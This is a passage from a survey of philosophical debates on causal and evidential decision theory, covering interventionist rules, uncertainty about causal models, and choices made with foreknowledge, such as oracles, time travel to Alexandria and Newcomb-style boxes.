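The next objection concerns Hitchcock's assumption that you are certain of one causal model. Stern illustrates the problem with two weather forecasters. You are sure that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on a given day have no causal connection. One forecaster gives each event a chance of 0.8, and the other gives each a chance of 0.4. You think either forecaster is equally likely to be right, so your probability for bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. This favours the first forecaster by two to one, so your probability for bad air should rise to about 0.67. Your beliefs therefore violate the Markov condition, even though each forecast satisfies it and your reasoning is sound.

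The same can happen with an intervention. Schwarz takes a case with the structure of the lesion and two hypotheses about the chances, which you consider equally likely. On the first, the chance that you will intervene to smoke and the chance that you will get cancer are both 0.9. On the second, both are 0.1. Within each hypothesis the two are independent, and your overall probability of cancer is 0.5. If you intervene to smoke, however, the first hypothesis becomes 90 per cent likely, and

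P(cancer | intervene to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If you intervene to abstain, the probability is 0.18. With the utilities used before, smoking scores −72 and abstaining −18, so the evidential rule recommends abstaining, even though you are certain that smoking is harmless and that your choice is an intervention.

Stern's repair is to evaluate each act within each causal model and then average the results, using your present confidence in the models as weights:

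U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × V(do(A), Kᵢ)

Each K is now a causal graph and a set of chances. On the first hypothesis smoking scores −80 and abstaining −90, and on the second they score 0 and −10. The averages are −40 and −50, so smoking is again the better choice. The evidence a choice gives about the hypotheses no longer matters, because their weights are the same for every act. The rule also suits people of limited intelligence. David Lewis's version of CDT uses hypotheses that specify how everything you care about depends on your act, whereas a causal graph needs only the variables that matter to the decision and their common causes.

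Schwarz replies that this repair makes interventions redundant. In Newcomb's problem, you can treat "the million is there" and "the box is empty" as two models with the same graph but different chances. The contents are certain in each model, so taking a box gives you no evidence about them. If you condition in the ordinary way within each model and then average the results, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. This is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the backgrounds. It also works for robots and is unaffected by muscle twitches, since it doesn't depend on whether an act is an intervention.

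Whether Schwarz is right depends on what the probabilities in a model stand for. If they are chances at the moment of choice, you already have the gene or you don't, so there are two models to average over. If they are frequencies in a population, there may be a single model in which half the people carry the gene. Conditioning on smoking in that model again gives a risk of 0.74, and to avoid this you have to either intervene or further divide the population by gene. Schwarz thinks that frequencies fit poorly with interventionist theories anyway. But medical advice usually starts from population statistics, and an intervention is at least a convenient way to get from those statistics to a recommendation. On either approach, the graph shows that you should hold fixed the gene and not, say, the state of your lungs.

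### The chances of your own choices

Stern once thought that uncertainty about the model was fatal to Glymour and Meek's project, but now considers that conclusion hasty. In Schwarz's example, your choice is evidence about cancer only because you are more likely to make it under one hypothesis than the other. If you had a 0.5 chance of intervening to smoke under both, doing so would favour neither hypothesis, and the probability of cancer would stay at 0.5.

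This holds generally. Suppose that your confidence in model i is αᵢ, that every model treats the choice A and the outcome O as independent, and that all of them give A the same probability c. Then

P(A and O) = Σᵢ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(O) = c × P(O)

so A and O are independent in your own beliefs too. The evidential rule, applied to interventions, then gives the same advice as CDT.

Stern considers two reasons why the models might agree about c. "Chance Indifference" is the view that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance, since unequal chances would push you towards one of them. "Chance Transparency" requires only that you be certain of the chance of each option. Stern connects it with the idea that people know what they are about to do without observing themselves. Transparency is enough for the models to agree about c when the choice is made without foreknowledge.

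Both conditions are hard to meet. Someone who has smoked for twenty years is unlikely to have an even chance of lighting the next cigarette, and she may have little idea what the chance is. Stern acknowledges that upbringing, genes and personality dispose people to choose in particular ways, and he does not claim that Chance Indifference is true. He suggests that its falsity may be the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations. Hitchcock's simplification avoids the difficulty, because someone who is certain of a single causal model cannot treat her choice as evidence for one model over another.

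## Choosing when you already know something about the outcome

Even someone who is certain of her causal model can have trouble choosing if she has foreknowledge. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of a future event that is caused by the event itself, as when a crystal ball shows you tomorrow. Lewis thought such decisions were harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem and excluded them from his version of causal decision theory. *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) quotes a 1982 letter in which Lewis says it is "completely unclear" what conduct would be rational. Hitchcock extends the interventionist analysis to these cases.

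### A coin that will land tails

Gallow imagines a bet on a fair coin. It costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, so you end up either $100 richer or $50 poorer. Before you decide, a reliable oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. You should obviously refuse. But suppose that your version of CDT weights outcomes only by their chances. It then values the bet at

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = +$25

and refusing at $0, whatever the oracle has said. Lewis himself held that your beliefs should follow the known chances only if you have no direct news of the result, and that otherwise they should follow the news. A rule of choice based on chances alone therefore ignores something that you rightly believe.

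Hitchcock's rule has two steps. You first intervene on the act in the causal model, which gives you the manipulated distribution, and only then condition that distribution on what you know. In Gallow's statement of the rule, the score of an act A is

H(A) = Σ P_A(w | E) × D(w)

where the sum runs over every complete way w that things could turn out. P_A is the manipulated distribution for A, E is your evidence, including any foreknowledge, and D(w) is how much you want w. If you intervene to bet, the coin still has a 0.5 chance of heads. Conditioning on tails then removes the heads cases, and the bet is worth −$50.

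Here you could take the steps in either order. Betting has no effect on the coin, so an intervention to bet does not change the probability of tails, and you discard the same cases whether before or after intervening. Gallow proves that this holds for any evidence about things your act does not affect. The order can matter only when you know something about an effect of the act, so Hitchcock's rule agrees with CDT in ordinary decisions.

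### The Library of Alexandria

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, describes a case in which you already know an effect. You have a time machine, history has a single course that nobody can change, and you want to rescue a document thought lost in the fire at the Library of Alexandria. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. You are competent and well equipped, so you may be confident that you would succeed if you tried to prevent it. But you also know that the library burned, so any such attempt will fail. Egan considers it irrational to pursue a plan that you know will fail, and argues that CDT can recommend it anyway. He says the same about cases with oracles. If an oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you, he thinks you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs.

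In Hitchcock's model of the case, as Stern describes it, you either send a fleet of fire trucks back in time or go back to steal one book. Either no books survive, one does, or all do, and history rules out only the last. Hitchcock represents the possibilities with three two-valued variables, T, F and C. On the natural reading, T represents whether you send the trucks or attempt the theft, F whether something would make the trucks fail, and C whether something would make the theft fail. All eight combinations are equally likely at first. Suppose saving all the books is worth 100 and saving one is worth 1.

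| | Ignoring the fire | Update, then intervene | Intervene, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the trucks would work | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Value of sending the trucks | 50 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Value of attempting the theft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Knowing that the library burned rules out the two combinations in which you send the trucks and nothing makes them fail. In four of the remaining six, the trucks would fail. In the other two, they would have worked, but you did not send them. If you update first and then intervene to send the trucks, you keep that one-in-three probability of success, so you count on a chance of rescuing a library that you know burned. With these probabilities, you would attempt the theft only if the whole library were worth less than one and a half times as much as a single volume.

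If you intervene first, four combinations remain in which you send the trucks, and the fire then excludes the two in which they succeed, so sending them is worth nothing. An intervention to steal still has an even chance of success, because the fire is no evidence about whether the theft succeeds. Hitchcock's rule therefore yields the recommendation that Egan thought a causal theory could not yield.

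Hitchcock acknowledges that the case assumes a doubtful kind of knowledge. Dummett argued in 1964 that you can affect the past only if you cannot get reliable independent information about the effects. Glymour suggested to Hitchcock that your knowledge of Alexandria might instead show that if you prevent the fire, you will somehow cause people to hide the books and the world to presume them destroyed. Or you might bring the books back to the present, which would also explain why they disappeared. Hitchcock keeps the assumption that most favours Egan.

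Glymour's suggestion matters because time travellers may be able to change what their evidence is evidence of. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) discuss an example by the philosopher Nikk Effingham. Effingham's future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. You could prevent the war without contradicting anything you have seen if you also deceived Effingham into believing that it had happened, poisoned him with polonium and sent him back in time. Likewise, if you know only that historians record a fire, sending the trucks may not be hopeless. The zero in the table is correct only if you know that the books were lost.

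### A door that will be broken

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* first gives a case in which he thinks Hitchcock's rule works. In this case smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening your lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Suppose that 80 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers get black lungs, and that half of the people with black lungs, and nobody else, get cancer. With the utilities used for the lesion, +10 for smoking and −100 for cancer, Hitchcock's rule gives smoking −40 and abstaining −50, because your risk of cancer is 0.5 either way. If you instead updated on the oracle's news before intervening, the intervention would reset the probability of black lungs to 0.8 if you smoke and 0.1 if you don't, so the news would make no difference. Smoking would then score −30 and abstaining −5. Stern finds it clear that you should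 smoke, since he thinks your lungs will blacken whatever you do.

He then argues that the rule goes wrong, as a causal theory, when the foreseen fact is a collider. In an example he takes from Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal everything he can. Your crystal ball shows your front door lying broken tomorrow morning. Should you kick it down yourself now, even though it would leave you with a sore foot?

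kick → broken door ← burglar

Suppose nobody else could break the door, a burglary has a value of −100 and the kick −1. If you don't kick, the broken door means the burglar came. If you do, the kick explains the damage, and the risk of burglary is back to 1 in 1,000. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should therefore kick, even though kicking doesn't affect which house the burglar picks.

| | Condition on the broken door | Intervene on the door |
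|---|---|---|
| Risk of burglary if you kick | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Risk of burglary if you don't | 1 | 0.001 |
| Value of kicking | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Value of not kicking | −100 | −0.1 |

The second column shows Stern's remedy, which is to treat the foreseen fact as the result of an intervention. This removes the arrows into it, so you reason as if the door will break for reasons unconnected with you or the burglar. Kicking it would then only hurt your foot. Stern shows how an interventionist can obtain the causal advice, but takes no position on whether that advice is right.

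Colliders of this kind also occur in real life. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die than those whose mothers did not, because the other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous. If an oracle told a pregnant woman that her baby would be underweight, Hitchcock's rule could give her a reason to start smoking.

Stern's remedy has you choose on the basis of something you have not learned. You know that the door will break, but you don't know that it will break for reasons independent of your choice, and Stern does not ask you to believe that it will. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he argues that when you deliberate, you should treat your choice as irrelevant to whatever you already take as settled. Ordinarily only the past is settled, but foreknowledge settles part of the future too, so you should set aside the cases in which your choice brings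 about what you foresee. In his later paper, Stern tries to derive this restriction from Chance Indifference, so the derivation is only as plausible as that principle. He argues that news about an effect of your choice would usually make one option more likely than another, and the choice would then not be genuine.

The remedy is also incomplete in the case that prompted Hitchcock's analysis. You know from the fire at Alexandria only that not all the books survived. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to one value, but here you have to leave open whether one volume survives or none. Stern therefore replaces the intervention with a weaker manipulation that excludes only the value on which all the books survive. Several manipulations do this, and they give the remaining two outcomes different probabilities. Stern leaves the choice between them to further work.

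His method is easiest to defend when nobody has seen the future. Suppose a medical test shows that your lungs are already black, but your statistical model has a variable only for their future condition. You then have to enter the result as a fact about an effect of your choice. You can accurately treat it as an intervention, because your lungs are black for reasons that your present choice cannot affect.

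### A sticker that changes nothing

Gallow objects to Hitchcock's rule with a Christmas example. Two gifts are under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains the year's most wanted toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. Getting the toy is worth 1 to you and getting the coal 0.

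If you intervene to put the sticker on your own gift, the toy is at first equally likely to be in either gift, and conditioning on the oracle's news then makes it certain that the toy is in yours. If you intervene to put the sticker on your sister's gift, the same calculation makes it certain that the toy is in hers. Hitchcock's rule therefore scores the first act 1 and the second 0, although the sticker doesn't move the toy. CDT gives both acts the same score, which is your present probability that the toy is in your gift.

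Gallow tests the intuition that you should sticker your own gift by asking you to imagine looking inside both gifts and then watching your sister choose. Suppose she would pay $90 to put the sticker on hers. Whether you have seen the toy or the coal in her gift, you can tell that she is wasting $90. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should find this convincing, since the same reasoning supports that choice.

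Gallow concludes that Hitchcock in effect sides with EDT when there is foreknowledge, and that Glymour and Meek were wrong to trace the whole dispute to whether a choice is an intervention. Even if everyone agrees that placing the sticker is an intervention, EDT still favours your own gift and CDT is still indifferent, so they disagree about what it is rational to do. Stern could answer that you have no genuine choice with such foreknowledge. Hitchcock cannot say this and keep his rule, because the rule is meant to advise people who have foreknowledge.

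In Gallow's own theory, you update first, as in CDT, but you hold different facts fixed when you suppose that you act differently. If you refuse a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you would have won had you bet, because betting would not have changed how the coin landed. Gallow therefore holds fixed every fact that your choice does not influence, including future facts with chances of 0.5. Holding the foreseen tails fixed makes the first bet worth −$50, the same as under Hitchcock's rule.

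The two theories disagree when the act influences the foreseen event. Suppose that you must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. Flipping the black coin wins you $90 on heads and loses you $90 on tails, while the white coin carries no bet. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. Hitchcock's rule values black at −$90 and white at $0. Gallow replies that if you flip the white coin, the oracle was talking about the white coin, and you have learned nothing about how the black one would have landed. By flipping white you turned down a bet worth $30 on average. If b is your probability of flipping black, then

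U(black) = b × (−$90) + (1 − b) × $30 = $30 − $120b

White is better if b is above 0.25 and black is better if b is below it, so as you become confident of either choice, CDT recommends the other. Gallow considers this a defect of CDT, but an old one that already occurs in Gibbard and Harper's story of a man choosing between Aleppo and Damascus. Death, who predicts the man's choices well, is waiting in the city he predicted the man would choose.

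Gallow's method also applies to Alexandria. If q is your probability of sending the trucks once you know about the fire, they are worth 50 × (1 − q), because they could have worked only in the cases where you don't send them. The theft is worth 0.5, so Gallow's version of CDT recommends the trucks until you are more than 99 per cent sure that you will send them. This may be an old problem, but Egan's objection still stands, and Hitchcock's rule avoids it.

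Gallow also rejects Stern's advice about the blackened lungs. You know that they will blacken, but not that they will blacken whatever you do. If smoking is almost the only cause and you smoke, the smoking kills you. If you find yourself abstaining, you should start to doubt the oracle.

The same complaint leads to a simpler objection. You can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Stern's method uses an intervention to hold that fact fixed, so you end up $100 richer even if you take the $1, and the method permits taking it. Hitchcock's rule does no better. If the $100 could not come from anywhere else, the rule requires conditioning on something that is impossible once you have intervened to take the $1. Stern answers that if you are certain the prediction holds because of the choice you are now making, you aren't making a genuine choice, and standards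 of rationality do not apply. On this answer, taking the $1 is still not irrational, though for a different reason.

### Price's bet that cannot lose

Price thinks that foreknowledge should change our view of causation rather than the rule of choice. He describes a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if you correctly call heads and $50 if you correctly call tails. A trustworthy informant with a crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99 per cent of the time. Going by the coin's even chances, calling heads has an expected value of $50 and calling tails $25. Going by the informant's figures, heads has an expected value of $1 and tails $49.50, and it seems obvious that you should call tails.

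Price argues that Lewis cannot consistently say so. If you have to bet, the news makes tails likely. If you can also decline, the news concerns only what happens given that you bet, and Lewis insisted that CDT must not use probabilities conditional on the act. Price infers that Lewis's theory would rely on the chances instead and recommend heads. It would be strange if being able to decline a free bet changed which side you should take.

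A causal theorist can reply that the bet cannot lose, so you should be nearly certain that you will take it, which makes your unconditional probability for tails close to 0.99. On these figures CDT favours tails once you are more than about 34 per cent confident that you will bet. But this reply does not work for another of Price's games, where the evidence depends on which option you pick, as it does in Newcomb's problem. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails tonight, and a transparent box contains $1,000. The crystal ball shows that tails follows 99 per cent of choices to take the opaque box alone, and heads follows 99 per cent of choices to take both.

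Price would take the opaque box alone in both games. He proposes that B causally depends on A if an expert agent, deciding whether to bring about A, would treat doing so as changing the probability of B. On this view, which fits his agency theory, causation is relative to the agent's point of view, and CDT and EDT cannot disagree. Taking one box counts as a way of getting the million. Gallow reports that Price accepts the parallel result for the Christmas case, in which you cause Santa to have given you the toy. In the lesion case, Price relies on a form of the tickle defence and does not say that abstaining from smoking would rid you of the gene.

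Price allows that you could keep the ordinary concept of causation and accept that it does not guide rational choice in strange cases. His advice about the boxes would be the same. Redefining causation therefore does little to persuade someone who takes both boxes, because she can dispute the advice whether or not he calls the relation causal.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne defend her right to do so. They argue that causal theorists can keep both their conception of rationality and their usual choices even when they have news from the future. They think each side can make the other's choice look absurd, and that this is a real drawback but not a failure of rationality. A causal theorist could say the same about sending fire trucks to Alexandria, but she would have to explain why a plan she knows will fail is merely absurd rather than irrational.
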